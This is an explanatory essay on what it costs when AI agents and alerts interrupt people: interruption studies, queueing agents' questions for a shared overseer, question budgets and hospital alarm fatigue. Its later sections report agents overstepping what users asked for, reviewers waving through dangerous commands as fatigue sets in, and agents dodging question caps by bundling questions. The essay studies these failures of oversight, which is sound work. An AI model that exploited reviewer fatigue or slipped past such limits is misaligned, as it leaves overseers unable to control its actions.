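| Stress, from 1 to 20 | 6.9 | 9.5 | 9.1 |
| Frustration, from 1 to 20 | 4.7 | 6.6 | 6.5 |
| Effort, from 1 to 20 | 9.5 | 11.0 | 11.5 |

The minutes exclude the time people spent answering the supervisor. Mark and colleagues suggest that people who expect interruptions work faster and write less to make up for the time they will lose, and that this puts them under more strain. A manager who looked only at minutes and errors would conclude that the interruptions had helped.

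Bailey and colleagues suggested that interruptions sped people up in an older study because its participants had been free to work at a comfortable pace. That can't explain the contrast with Mark's experiment, where people were also told to be quick. The kind of work may matter more, since people in a hurry can write a shorter email but have no way to shorten a sum. Marsh (2010), in *Single And Multiple Interruptions Increase Task Performance Time*, reports the opposite of Mark's result. Interruptions made tasks take longer but had no effect on stress, pressure or flow. An airline therefore can't assume that lost time and strain rise together, and would need to measure both among its own clerks. It would also need to measure them for longer than Mark's 20-minute rounds, which were too short to show whether people adapt, wear out or stop reading the requests properly.

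### Coding assistants that interrupt

In more recent experiments, an AI assistant does the interrupting. Pu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Assistance or Disruption?*, gave 18 programmers three versions of a coding assistant. The first responded only to prompts and comments in the code. The second also sent messages and changed code unprompted, and the third did the same with a cursor showing where it was working. On a seven-point scale, participants rated the disruption at 1.6 for the first version, 4.6 for the second and 3.8 for the third. The cursor may have helped, but the difference between the second and third scores was not statistically significant.

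In return, participants needed about 20 seconds to make sense of each contribution from the two proactive versions, compared with 35 seconds for the version that waited for them. Many said they felt more efficient, but they did not finish significantly sooner. Participants made use of 53% of the proactive versions' 398 interventions, found 12% disruptive, and ignored or didn't notice the other 35%. That 35% includes both messages that took none of their attention and messages they had to read before deciding to ignore them.

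The researchers had also programmed the assistant to step in when a programmer stopped typing, assuming that an idle person has attention to spare. Participants said that when they stopped typing they were usually thinking through a problem. A product that assumes people are free when they stop typing would set its lowest price on their attention at some of the worst times to interrupt. BusyBody might have avoided this mistake because it learned from each user's own reports of how busy they were.

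Professional developers were also more receptive between pieces of work. Kuo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI*, added an assistant to a commercial code editor and followed 15 developers for five days at work. Developers engaged with 52% of the suggestions it made just after they had committed code (saved a finished change to the project's history). They dismissed 62% of the suggestions it made just after they had rejected one of its edits. They took 45 seconds on average to interpret unprompted suggestions and 101 seconds to interpret answers they had asked for. Good timing may explain part of that gap, but developers may also have asked for help with harder problems.

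Both assistants were offering help, so they could wait for a good moment or keep quiet. An agent that needs permission often has to stop work until it gets an answer, and waiting for the user's next commit may be worse than interrupting.

An agent also takes up the user's attention while it is working. Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, interviewed 12 people who used agents daily at a large technology company. The participants could not predict how long a run would last: it might finish "within five seconds, or like an hour". Ten of them often watched the agent in case it went wrong, which felt like wasted time. Eleven switched to other work, and some got absorbed in it for longer than they intended. Because the agent may finish, get stuck or need an answer at any moment, a person who switches to other work still has to keep an eye on it. Resumption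 lag does not measure this, because the user's attention can be divided even if the agent never asks a question.

The researchers then built a side chat where users could ask about the agent's work and plan their next step while they waited. In a trial with 16 people, participants felt less distracted and switched away less, but their mental workload increased.

### Whether everyone's hour should have the same price

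Even a perfect measurement of the burden would not settle how many dollars it is worth. What people will pay to avoid an interruption depends on how much money they have, and that can change whose case gets escalated. In the dispute over the $100 legroom seat, the airline's agent should escalate if the passenger's wait is worth less than $8. Suppose two passengers would dislike the wait equally, but one would pay $5 to avoid it and the other, who is much richer, would pay $20. Based on those amounts, the agent would send the poorer passenger's case to a clerk and refuse the richer passenger without asking the clerk.

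The poorer passenger has to wait, but she also has a better chance of getting her $100, so a low price on her attention is not entirely bad for her. It is plainly unfair, though, when one person answers and another benefits. If an agent needs a fact that either passenger could supply, and it prices their time by willingness to pay, it will ask the poorer one every time.

Wages are easier to find out. If an airline pays a clerk $30 an hour, an eight-minute review costs it $4. Bachar and colleagues priced their content moderators' time in the same way. This is a fair estimate of what the employer loses, but it leaves out the extra stress that Mark and colleagues measured, which doesn't affect the payroll unless somebody falls ill or quits. If the airline moved its reviews to an office where clerks earn a quarter as much, each review would cost $1. Counting only the $20 it loses on each error,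 the airline would then raise the asking threshold from 80% to 95%. The new clerks would get many more requests, although nothing suggests that they find interruptions less tiring.

Governments face a similar problem when they decide whether to pay for a road, because much of the benefit is time saved by people with very different incomes. *Preparing a Benefit-Cost Analysis* (2026), a US Department of Transportation presentation for grant applicants, uses the example of a level crossing that delays 1,000 cars a day by two minutes each. It values each person's time at $21.80 an hour, whoever they are, and assumes 1.52 people per car, so removing the delay is worth $403,155 a year.

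In its *Benefit-Cost Analysis Guidance for Discretionary Grant Programs* (2022), USDOT encourages applicants to use local data for many things but asks them to use its national values for travel time, so they cannot simply substitute a higher value for a wealthy suburb. According to USDOT's *Revised Departmental Guidance on Valuation of Travel Time in Economic Analysis* (2025), these values are percentages of average hourly income that vary with the purpose, mode and distance of the trip. A comparison by Caltrans (2026), California's transport department, lists the current federal values as $21.80 an hour for local personal travel, $28.20 for personal travel between cities and $59.50 for a transit rail operator. Time spent waiting counts double, but the values within each category are the same for everyone.

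At the doubled rate of $43.60 an hour, the legroom passenger's wait costs $8 after 11 minutes. If a clerk can settle the matter in less time than that, the agent should escalate, whatever the passenger earns. The transport figure fits only roughly, because a passenger whose claim sits in a queue overnight isn't waiting the way someone on a platform is. Only the time she spends on hold or checking for a reply should count in full.

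A single value for everyone also leaves out how hard each person is concentrating, which Horvitz and Apacible set out to measure. But the double rate for waiting shows that a price can vary with the situation without varying with the person's income. A designer could set one hourly value for everybody and multiply it by a factor for concentration. The designer would still have to choose that factor, since neither the transport rules nor the interruption experiments supply it.

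### What a minute a day adds up to

Giving everyone's time the same value lets researchers add up small demands on many people. *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities* (Herley, 2009) did this for computer security advice, such as checking web addresses for signs of phishing, in which criminals imitate a real site to steal passwords. The paper valued each American adult's time at $14.50 an hour, twice the minimum wage. With 180 million adults online, an hour of everyone's time was worth $2.6 billion, and a minute of each person's day was worth $15.9 billion over a year.

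Phishing cost Americans about $60 million a year, or 33 cents per user, according to an estimate from Herley's earlier work. If everyone had spent a minute a day checking web addresses, the time would have been worth about 265 times the losses. Even at the minimum wage, advice that took more than 2.6 minutes a year to follow would have used time worth more than the losses it could prevent. Banks usually refunded victims, so most of the loss did not fall on users. Herley concludes that people who ignored the advice were behaving rationally.

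He found the same imbalance in browser warnings about certificates, the digital documents used to verify a website's identity. As far as he could tell, every warning users saw was a false alarm, and he knew of no evidence that one had ever saved anyone from harm. He compares the experts who issue such advice to villagers who overgraze a common pasture. Each instruction may do some good, but the experts decide how much to ask of users without counting the time and effort it takes, and the instructions pile up.

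One weakness of the phishing comparison is that Herley measured losses when many people were already taking some care. If they had all stopped, criminals might have stolen far more than $60 million. On the other hand, he counted only the seconds people would spend following the advice. The interruption experiments suggest that a minute split into scattered pieces can take up more of someone's time than a minute in one block, because people may need time to recover after each piece.

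The same arithmetic applies to an agent's requests. If they take one minute of a user's time every day, then at the federal rate of $21.80 an hour they use up about $133 worth of each user's time a year, or $133 million for a product with a million users. The requests are worth making if they prevent at least that much harm to the users or anyone else. Asking before deleting a company's customer records could easily meet that standard, but asking before listing the files in a folder almost certainly would not.

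## One overseer and many agents

When one person oversees several agents, a question from one agent can delay the others as well as interrupt that person's work. Suppose two of the airline's agents need the refunds clerk at the same time. One is helping a passenger whose connecting flight leaves within the hour, and the other is checking whether a blurred hotel receipt from March is good enough for a claim. Each answer takes the clerk five minutes, and the other task waits while she gives it. The formula for a single agent's asking threshold has no term for that delay.

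Each task has a delay weight, which is the loss for every period the task remains unfinished. For example, if a period is five minutes, the connection might have a weight of 5 and the receipt a weight of 1.

| What the clerk answers first | Delay cost, first period | Delay cost, second period | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The connection | 5 + 1 | 1 | 7 |
| The receipt | 5 + 1 | 5 | 11 |

The total would be 6 if each question had its own clerk. Sharing one clerk adds 1 to that total if she answers the heavier question first and 5 if she answers the lighter one first.

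Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, build this delay into the decision to ask. Their "pairwise price of shared attention" is the extra cost that two tasks incur when they share one person under the best possible plan, compared with each having a person of its own. In the example it is 1. If both questions need a human answer and the agents have no other work to do, the price has a simple formula:

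pairwise price = lower delay weight / chance that the person is available in a given period

If the clerk is away from her desk half the time, the price doubles to 2, because the receipt then waits two extra periods on average. The price follows from the delay weights and how often the clerk is free, and the airline decides much of both.

### Four costs, and questions an agent can withdraw

In the full model, each agent has a task with some work it can do alone and one missing fact. The running example is a purchasing manager whose agents each handle one purchase. Each agent needs to know the longest acceptable delivery time, which may appear in earlier orders. In each period an agent can search those orders or do its other work. It can also send the manager a question, which waits until she is available, and she answers at most one per period. A central controller makes all these choices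 to minimise the sum of four costs. The last column below shows who would normally bear each cost in an office, though this is not part of the model.

| Cost | When it arises | Who would normally bear it |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | Every period in which a task is unfinished | Whoever needs the result |
| Search | Each search of the records | Whoever pays for the computing |
| Notification | Each question sent | The person interrupted |
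| Answering | Each question answered | The person who answers, or her employer |

The model covers when to ask and whose question comes first. It leaves out the risk of a mistake, because answers and successful searches are always right and an agent never proceeds on a guess.

An agent can keep searching after it asks the manager a question. If it finds the fact before she gets to the question, it withdraws the question, and she bears only the cost of the notification. That cost largely determines how soon the agent should ask. In one example, there is a 60% chance that the fact is in the records, and if it is there, each search has a 50% chance of finding it. Each period of delay costs 1, an answer costs 1, and a search costs 0.1. The manager is available half the time. If a notification costs 1.5 or less, the agent should ask at once and keep searching while it waits. If a notification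 costs 8, the agent should ask after three failed searches, and if it costs 60, after six.

Letting an agent withdraw its questions can increase the manager's work. In another example, an agent that cannot withdraw a question searches first and asks only if the search fails, so the manager has to answer half the time. An agent that can withdraw asks immediately, and she has to answer 75% of the time. The total cost falls slightly, from 3.60 to 3.55. Delay and search costs fall from 2.60 to 1.80, but the manager's costs, from notification and answering, rise from 1.00 to 1.75.

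Wang, Liu and Wang conclude that designers should not judge agents solely by how rarely they ask. That is sound advice if the manager wants the purchases done and will happily answer more questions to get them sooner. But if a clerk answers the questions and somebody else gets the faster result, her burden rises by 75% to improve the total by a little over 1%.

### Why agents cannot rank their own questions

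Wang, Liu and Wang prove that if each agent scores its own question and the clerk takes the highest, no score always picks the right question. Their counterexample has three tasks, retold here with the airline's agents. The connection now has a weight of 4, and there is a 75% chance that one search of the airline's records will settle it. The receipt has a weight of 1 and a 10% chance. A request to change seats has a weight of 0.5, and only the clerk can answer it. She is always available, and searching, notifying and answering cost almost nothing.

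| Who is waiting | Expected cost if she answers the connection first | The receipt first | The seat change first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connection and receipt | 6.100 | 6.135 | – |
| All three | 7.650 | 7.360 | 7.860 |

When only the connection and the receipt are waiting, the clerk should answer the connection first, because delaying it does more harm. When the seat change joins the queue, she should answer the receipt first. If she answered the connection first, the receipt's agent would probably search without success, leaving her both the receipt and the seat change. If she answers the receipt first, a search will probably settle the connection in the meantime, leaving only the seat change. The seat change thus reverses the order of the other two tasks, though neither has changed. An agent's own urgency, even when reported perfectly, is therefore not enough to determine its place in the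 queue.

Calculating the best plan for a whole queue soon becomes impractical because the number of possible situations multiplies with every task. The researchers' Pairwise Coordination Policy instead solves each task alone and each pair of tasks exactly, then estimates the cost of any situation by adding the single-task costs and the pairwise prices. In each period, the controller chooses the plan with the lowest sum of immediate cost and estimated future cost, then observes the result. The policy is optimal when at most two tasks still lack their fact. When no search can succeed any more, its cost is at most twice the optimum.

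On 864 synthetic cases with three or four tasks each, the pairwise policy came within 0.07% of the optimal cost on average and within 1.87% at worst. Its cost was 18% lower than always asking about the heaviest task first, 31% lower than asking in random order, and 29% lower than searching once and then asking. Compared with a policy that plans each task sensibly but ignores the queue, it reduced the cost by only 1.1% on average, so most of the improvement over the three cruder rules comes from planning each task well. Accounting for the queue helps more as the queue grows. In simulations with 48 tasks, the pairwise policy reduced the cost by 12.1% compared with the policy that ignores the queue, and the human answered about five fewer questions.

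The researchers also ran the policies with real language-model agents. In each run, four agents had to choose the cheapest of four suppliers that could deliver in time, without knowing the deadline. A search gave an agent six documents, which contained the deadline only if the search had succeeded. The agents made all 640 supplier choices correctly, so any difference in cost came from coordination. When the scripted human was available a quarter of the time and searching was expensive, the pairwise policy saved 11.2% compared with ignoring the queue. With only ten runs per setting, the savings varied widely, though the researchers' model predicted a similar figure, 9.4%. When the human was always available and searching was expensive, the two policies cost exactly the same.

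### Who chose the weights

All of these results take the delay weights as given. In the synthetic cases, Wang, Liu and Wang drew them at random from four values, and in the supplier experiment every task had a weight of 1. The purchasing manager could reasonably set the weights herself, since the purchases are hers, but an airline would set them for its passengers.

Suppose the airline sets the weights by revenue. The passenger with the connection has already paid for a cheap ticket, and making her wait five more minutes costs the airline very little, so her task gets a weight of 1. The receipt is for an employee of a large corporate client, so that task gets a weight of 5. The controller now sends the clerk the receipt first and records a total of 7, the lowest possible. With weights based on how urgently each passenger needs an answer, the same order totals 11, and the passenger with the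 connection may miss her flight. The policy is optimal in both cases because it minimises the delay cost as the airline defined it.

No log would reveal a wrong weight, because the total that measures the policy's success uses the same weights. An operator can discover a wrong estimate of the human's availability by checking how often the human was in fact free. Wang, Liu and Wang tested the effect of giving the controller wrong probabilities. When it underestimated the human's availability by 0.2, for example, the average gap from the optimum rose to 0.74%, which was worse than for the policy that ignores the queue. Their main test of wrong inputs did not alter the weights.

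Letting the people in the queue set their own weights would not work for long, since every passenger has a reason to claim a 5. So far, agents are no better at setting weights. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) examines work at the company that makes the Claude models, where employees often run several agents at once. In *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, Hochstein (2026), who writes about software failures, cites an engineer's complaint from the study that some agents ask for help with the equivalent of opening a juice box as urgently as others report a bleeding finger. Hochstein says this happens because the agents lack a good picture of the engineer's goals and current state. Without that picture, an agent can't choose a sensible weight for its own question or anyone else's.

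### A cap instead of a price

A designer who doesn't want to choose weights can limit the number of questions instead. In *Ask Less, Ask Better*, Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026) tested such interruption budgets with eight language models in customer service for retail, airlines, telecoms and shopping assistance. Each agent served one user, who began with a vague request and gave details only when asked.

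To see what the budgets saved, they needed a measure of how much attention a conversation takes. Counting questions would treat a sensible one and a pointless one alike, so they add two surcharges to each:

user-attention cost = sum over all questions of (1 + reading effort + avoidability)

A language model judge rates each question's readability from 0 to 20 and its value, or how much it is worth asking, from 0 to 10. Reading effort is 1 − readability/20, and avoidability is 1 − value/10. Each question counts as 1 unit plus its reading effort and avoidability, so a question with a readability of 16 and a value of 8 counts as 1 + 0.2 + 0.2, or 1.4 units. If the refund agent asks the passenger, in perfectly clear words, for a booking number she has already typed in, the total is close to 2.

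The researchers decided to weight both surcharges equally before collecting any human judgments. They then asked two professional annotators to compare pairs of conversations with the same number of questions. Excluding ties, the annotators found the conversation with the higher attention cost more tiring 75% of the time. The avoidability score alone predicted their judgments about as well as the full formula, while question length did little better than chance, which suggests that avoidable questions tire people more than long ones do.

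| Most questions allowed | Cut in attention cost | Task reward kept | Benefit of asking kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 73% | 86% | 49% |
| Two | 52% | 92% | 71% |
| Three | 36% | 94% | 80% |

Task reward is the benchmark's score for doing what the user wanted. An agent that asks nothing already gets most of that reward, so a question budget has little effect on the figures in the third column. The last column shows only what questions add to the reward, and a one-question budget loses half of that addition.

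Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on the user. Zhang and colleagues multiply the attention cost by a valuation, which is how much reward a user would give up to avoid one unit of that cost, and subtract the result from the reward. With a budget of three, agents lose about 1.8 points of reward, on a scale of 100, for each unit of attention they save, so the break-even valuation is about 0.02, or two points. Users who would give up more than that to avoid a unit are better off with the budget, and the rest are better off letting the agent ask freely. Reporting a cap this way is useful because users can see the valuation it implies and decide whether to accept it, a decision an airline makes for them when it sets one budget for everybody.

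The researchers also tried pricing questions directly. An agent estimated how much an answer would reduce its uncertainty about what the user wanted, and asked the question only if the gain exceeded a threshold. This did not lower attention cost. When three GPT models had to meet both the price and a budget, they asked less valuable questions than with the budget alone and earned 4.6 fewer points at equal cost. The problem was the agents' estimates, which did not correlate with the judge's ratings of value among the questions the agents approved. In theory, a price can do better than a cap, but only if the agent can tell which questions are worth asking.

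Caps have their own faults. The researchers' cap counts messages, and a typical message contained about two questions, so an agent can get around the limit by putting more questions in each message. The cap also exempts exchanges that the company's policy requires, such as proving one's identity. These take up the same passenger's time, although the researchers separately report the savings with those exchanges included. If an agent keeps asking after it has used up its budget, the test software replies in the user's place, "I'm sorry, I don't have time to answer more questions." The user never sees the question, so she can't say that she has time for it, even if it is the one about her father's seat.

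The best number of questions also depends on the model. In telecoms, with no cap on questions, GPT-4.1 asked 5.7 per conversation and gained 5.5 points from them, while GPT-6-Astra asked 1.6 and gained 31.9. At a valuation of 0.03, the three models that were best at asking did best with two or three questions, and the other five did best with one.

Another language model, GPT-5.5, simulated all the users in these experiments, and the results depended on how forthcoming it was. The researchers built an agent that checks each proposed question against a memory of the user's earlier answers. With GPT-6-Astra and a one-question budget, the agent raised reward by 11.7 points when users revealed only what it asked about. It lowered reward by 2.5 points when users followed the benchmarks' original instructions, and nobody knows which behavior is closer to that of real customers.

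A budget for each conversation also doesn't limit the overseer's queue. If twenty agents may each ask the same person two questions, she can still get forty. Limiting the total would protect her, but a few agents with trivial questions could use up the limit before an urgent one arrives, so somebody would still have to choose weights.

### Scarcity and the staff rota

Both approaches treat the person's attention as scarce and aim to ration it in the best way. That scarcity depends partly on how many people the operator employs. Suppose ten questions arrive together, each with a delay weight of 1 and each needing a human answer. If one clerk answers them all, the total weighted delay is 1 + 2 + … + 10, or 55. Two clerks reduce it to 30, and three reduce it to 22. If the airline instead doubles its agents and twenty questions reach one clerk, the total is 210.

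A long queue affects the agent's decisions as well as waiting times. In the dispute over the $100 legroom seat, adding $10 to the cost of escalating was enough to make the agent refuse the passenger without asking. A busy clerk has the same effect if each new case causes $10 worth of delay to the others, even though the evidence is the same as on a quiet day. The agent's calculation is correct given the queue, but the airline's rota produced that queue.

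Companies already adjust for this. Wang, Liu and Wang cite the restaurant-booking company OpenTable, whose customer-service agents follow escalation rules with thresholds that can change when staffing is tight. Salesforce, which sells the agent software, reports in *OpenTable dishes out faster restaurant and diner help with Agentforce* that the agent for diners resolves most queries itself. It says the agent transfers the other diners to a member of staff during business hours, and after hours takes their name and email address and opens a case for the next day. That is too late for a diner with a table booked for the same night. OpenTable may be right not to pay staff to handle such cases at night, but a diner at 10 pm experiences that decision about wages as a limit of the agent.

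At Anthropic, Wilmers and colleagues found that by August 2026 agents in interactive sessions were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. They call human attention the bottleneck. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* that 80% of the elapsed time in Claude sessions was spent waiting for a human. Employees have responded by managing the agents, and this work grew from 10% to 22% of their interactive sessions. Hochstein notes that some employees built an agent to triage the other agents' requests. Whoever writes that agent's instructions is choosing delay weights, even if the instructions contain no numbers.

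Hochstein also makes the good point that the study never discusses whether keeping the agents busy matters to the business. An agent doesn't mind waiting, so a delay matters only if a person needs the result. If most of those waiting agents are working on things nobody needs today, their delay weights should be close to zero, and the bottleneck is much less serious than it appears from the 80% figure.

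Hiring has fallen as the number of agents has grown. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that the share of junior people among Anthropic's new technical hires fell from 27% to 9%. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), based on interviews at 58 companies that use Claude, describes few layoffs but reduced hiring. This evidence doesn't show that hiring more people would have shortened the agents' queues. Hiring managers at Anthropic now look for judgment and autonomy, which new graduates may not yet have. But people develop judgment on the job, and Hochstein worries that an industry that stops hiring juniors will eventually run out of seniors. Companies would then have too few qualified overseers, partly because of their own hiring decisions.

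Adding a second clerk halves the load of escalations, because any clerk with the authority to decide can handle them. But a query often has to go to the person who started the agent, because a new colleague can't say which of two designs she had in mind. She can give each question more attention only if fewer agents ask, or if they search longer before asking. She may not be free to choose either option. One Anthropic employee described an "eternal pressure" to move as fast as possible and use Claude for everything. Under that pressure, the employer largely determines how many agents compete for her attention, even if she starts each one herself.

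## How repeated requests wear attention out

The more agents a person oversees, the more requests she has to answer, and she is unlikely to read the fiftieth as carefully as the first. This decline is called alarm fatigue, and it can happen when requests are frequent, repetitive or mostly needless. A needless question therefore makes her less likely to notice when a later one concerns something dangerous.

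Most of the research comes from hospitals. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* (Xie, Liu and He, 2026) separates two kinds of hospital warning. A rule, an order or a prediction triggers a software alert, for instance when a doctor prescribes two drugs that interact badly. A bedside device sounds a monitor alarm when a patient's heart rate crosses a limit or a sensor slips off. An agent's request for approval is more like the software alert, because it interrupts someone who is making a decision and who can usually dismiss it with a click.

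### Overload and desensitisation

Researchers have proposed two mechanisms for alarm fatigue. One is overload, in which people receive more warnings than they have time to sort, so they miss the useful ones. The other is desensitisation, in which people stop responding to a warning because they have seen it so often, even when they have time to read it.

Some definitions assume the second mechanism, desensitisation. *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (Drew, Harris and colleagues, 2014) says that numerous alarms desensitise clinicians, and *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* (Alruwaili, Paul-Chima and Nneoma, 2026) calls alert fatigue a "progressive desensitisation". If the cause is overload, designers should make agents ask fewer needless questions, but if it is desensitisation, changing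 the look of the prompts now and then might be enough.

In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (2017), Ancker, Edwards and colleagues tested both explanations on the records of 112 primary-care clinicians in and around New York City. Over three and a half years, the clinicians' software showed them about 1.27 million reminders of recommended care, such as vaccinations and diabetes tests, and 326,000 warnings about drug interactions and allergies. The typical clinician accepted 19% of the reminders and almost none of the drug warnings.

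The results for reminders are consistent with overload. With each additional reminder per patient visit, clinicians became 30% less likely to accept a given reminder. This drop is relative, so if clinicians accepted 20% of reminders when they got three per visit, they would accept about 14% with four and 10% with five. About a quarter of the reminders repeated one that the same clinician had already seen for the same patient that year, and each five-percentage-point rise in the share of repeats was associated with a 10% drop in acceptance. Clinicians who saw more patients were no less responsive, so the number of reminders per visit seems to have mattered more than the total amount of work.

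To test for desensitisation, Ancker and colleagues followed six newly introduced reminders for at least six months each. If desensitisation were occurring, acceptance would peak early and then decline. This happened with only one reminder, for flu vaccination in people over 65, probably because patients who came in later had already been vaccinated elsewhere.

Six reminders are too few to rule out desensitisation. Ancker and colleagues cite an earlier study in which clinicians' response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to about 35% over 36 weeks. The evidence for overload is also limited, because the researchers compared clinicians with each other and did not change how many reminders anyone received, so those with more reminders may have differed in other ways. Clinicians who got more drug warnings per visit also accepted more of their reminders,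 the opposite of the effect expected from overload.

They also cite a hospital that removed irrelevant drug alerts, after which its pharmacists overrode 86% of alerts instead of 93%. The drop doesn't show that the pharmacists became more attentive, because removing alerts that everyone overrides would lower the rate even if nobody read the remaining ones more closely.

The finding about repeats may be the most useful one for AI agents. If a coding agent asks its user forty times in an afternoon whether it may run the same harmless test, its designer can remove the repeated requests without settling which mechanism wears attention out.

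### False alarms, and an alert that clinicians could not wave through

Drew and colleagues recorded all 2,558,760 alarms from the monitors at 77 intensive-care beds in San Francisco over 31 days. Most appeared only as text on a screen, but 381,560 made a sound, which is 187 per bed per day, or about one every eight minutes. Four nurse scientists examined 12,671 alarms for six heart-rhythm disturbances and judged 88.8% of them false. One patient, whose weak heart signal the monitor kept misreading, produced 45% of those 12,671 alarms, so the false-alarm rate for a typical patient may be quite different.

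Another patient's monitor raised 211 alarms an hour for six days. The hospital's default was to warn when a heart rate passed 130, and this patient's averaged between 130 and 135 because of a condition the staff already knew about. A nurse could have raised the limit to 150, but nobody did. Drew and colleagues suggest that the monitor should propose a new limit in such cases. Until somebody changes the setting, the alarms take some attention from everyone within earshot, including patients trying to sleep and relatives who don't know that the alarms mean nothing.

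The study counted alarms but did not measure how nurses responded, so it documents only the conditions for alarm fatigue. The researchers illustrate the possible consequences with a death that the press reported in 2010. A patient's monitor had sounded several low-heart-rate alarms before a cardiac arrest, and no one working on the unit that day recalled hearing them. Federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed.

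A hospital can try to get round the problem by making a warning hard to dismiss. Brian Strom and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania tested this in a randomised trial published in 2010. Their alert warned against combining warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots, with a common antibiotic, because taking both makes bleeding more likely. Penn Medicine, the university's health system, calls the alert a "nearly hard stop". It blocked the order unless the clinician certified, by a deliberately inconvenient method, that the patient needed both drugs. Nearly 2,000 clinicians received either this alert or the usual intervention from a pharmacist. They dropped the order after 57.2% of the new alerts, compared with 13.5% of the usual interventions.

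The university's review board ended the trial after six months because four patients had been delayed in getting a drug they needed immediately. The delays lasted up to three days, according to International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment*. Penn Medicine said that none of the four came to harm, but Fierce Healthcare's *How hard or soft should a computerized physician order entry alert be?* quotes Strom saying that putting the alert in place "actually hurt people". The board had at first rejected the trial because it was so sure the alert would work that it thought withholding it from the comparison group would be unethical.

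The trial measured dropped orders, not bleeds, so we can't tell from it whether the alert prevented more harm than it caused. It does show that a prompt that works can burden people who never see it. The researchers chose how much to inconvenience clinicians, but four patients also faced delays. Similarly, an airline that made its clerks write a justification for every refund would probably catch more mistaken payments, but passengers with a good claim would wait longer for their money.

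Ordinary alerts can still be useful. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a review of 69 studies, found that almost all reported better prescribing. Clinicians can override an alert most of the time and still change an order when it contains information they had missed.

### One dangerous command among many harmless ones

Coding agents send requests at a rate approaching that of hospital monitor alarms. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 people who use such agents in software work, one of whom complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". Of the 107 people who answered the follow-up survey's questions about permissions, 34% said they had become less careful over time, and 21% said they approved requests by default. People may well understate their own carelessness, so the true figures could be higher.

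Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, can ask the user before running a command or send the command to an automated check that blocks dangerous ones. The company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment that measured what reviewers catch. In it, 1,053 paid professional testers worked on coding tasks in an environment set up for the study. They knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only the text was different, so approving it had no effect. The automated check judged the same commands.

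The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and the check caught 89%. Anthropic also reports how many cases only one of them got right, and the other cells of this table can be calculated from the totals.

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The check's blocking rate stayed the same throughout.

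Anthropic had an interest in the result, because it ran the experiment on its own product and soon made the automated check the default for many customers. The testers had no project of their own to lose, which may have made them careless, although knowing that they were being evaluated may have made them more careful. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the decline comes from comparing different people, and Anthropic doesn't say how many were in the early and late groups. It also doesn't report how often the check blocked safe commands, which matters because a check that blocked everything would have scored 100%.

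Anthropic also has some evidence from real projects. Among sessions its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those using the check. But a language model graded the sessions, and users who review commands by hand may do riskier work than those who don't.

Even if the experiment is accurate, attention wearing out within a session explains only a small part of what the testers missed. Had they caught 17% of the dangerous commands throughout, they would have stopped about 179 instead of 143 and still approved the other 874. Some testers may have arrived with the habit of approving everything, which a new session would not undo.

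The prompts themselves may be another cause. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line and little else. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run "python3 setup.py". Even a fully alert programmer could miss the danger, because the request looks routine but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the file contains.

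People did much better in an experiment with clearer prompts, which described each action in plain language. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had people from outside the software industry supervise an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. The 34 people who had to decide on every action blocked 59.6% of the seven that overstepped. They also had far more practice at spotting problems than Anthropic's testers, who each had a single dangerous command to find.

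Yan's other two groups complicate the idea that fewer prompts make people more careful.

| How the group handled permissions | Average requests per person | Unrequested actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Approved or denied every action | 18 | 60% |
| A model let routine actions through and asked about the rest | 10 | 54% |
| Followed rules the person had set in advance | 11 | 40% |

In the second group, seven of the ten requests concerned actions nobody had asked for, yet people did no better than those who saw all 18. Members of the third group could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action. They chose "ask" for 81% of their rules, then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions that came up. Perhaps having set rules made them feel protected. The session took only a couple of minutes, which may be too short to tire anyone, so the experiment doesn't contradict the decline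 Anthropic found over 50 prompts. But it suggests that an operator who cuts the number of requests should check whether people read the remaining ones better.

Reviewers may be unable to tell whether they are still paying attention. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks with an agent that sometimes introduced a defect without any visible sign of failure. Participants often missed these defects but remained highly confident. Asking reviewers about their attention is therefore a poor substitute for testing it.

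### The falling value of a review

Suppose that one in every 1,000 of an agent's requests would cause a $10,000 loss if the programmer approved it. Each request then carries an average risk of $10, and a review is worth $10 times the share of dangerous requests that the programmer catches. The values below use Anthropic's detection rates.

| Who reviews the request | Dangerous requests caught | Value of the review |
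|---|---|---|
| A person early in a session | 17% | $1.70 |
| A person after 50 or more prompts | 5% | $0.50 |
| The automated check | 89% | $8.90 |
| A person in addition to the automated check | 0.6% more | $0.06 |

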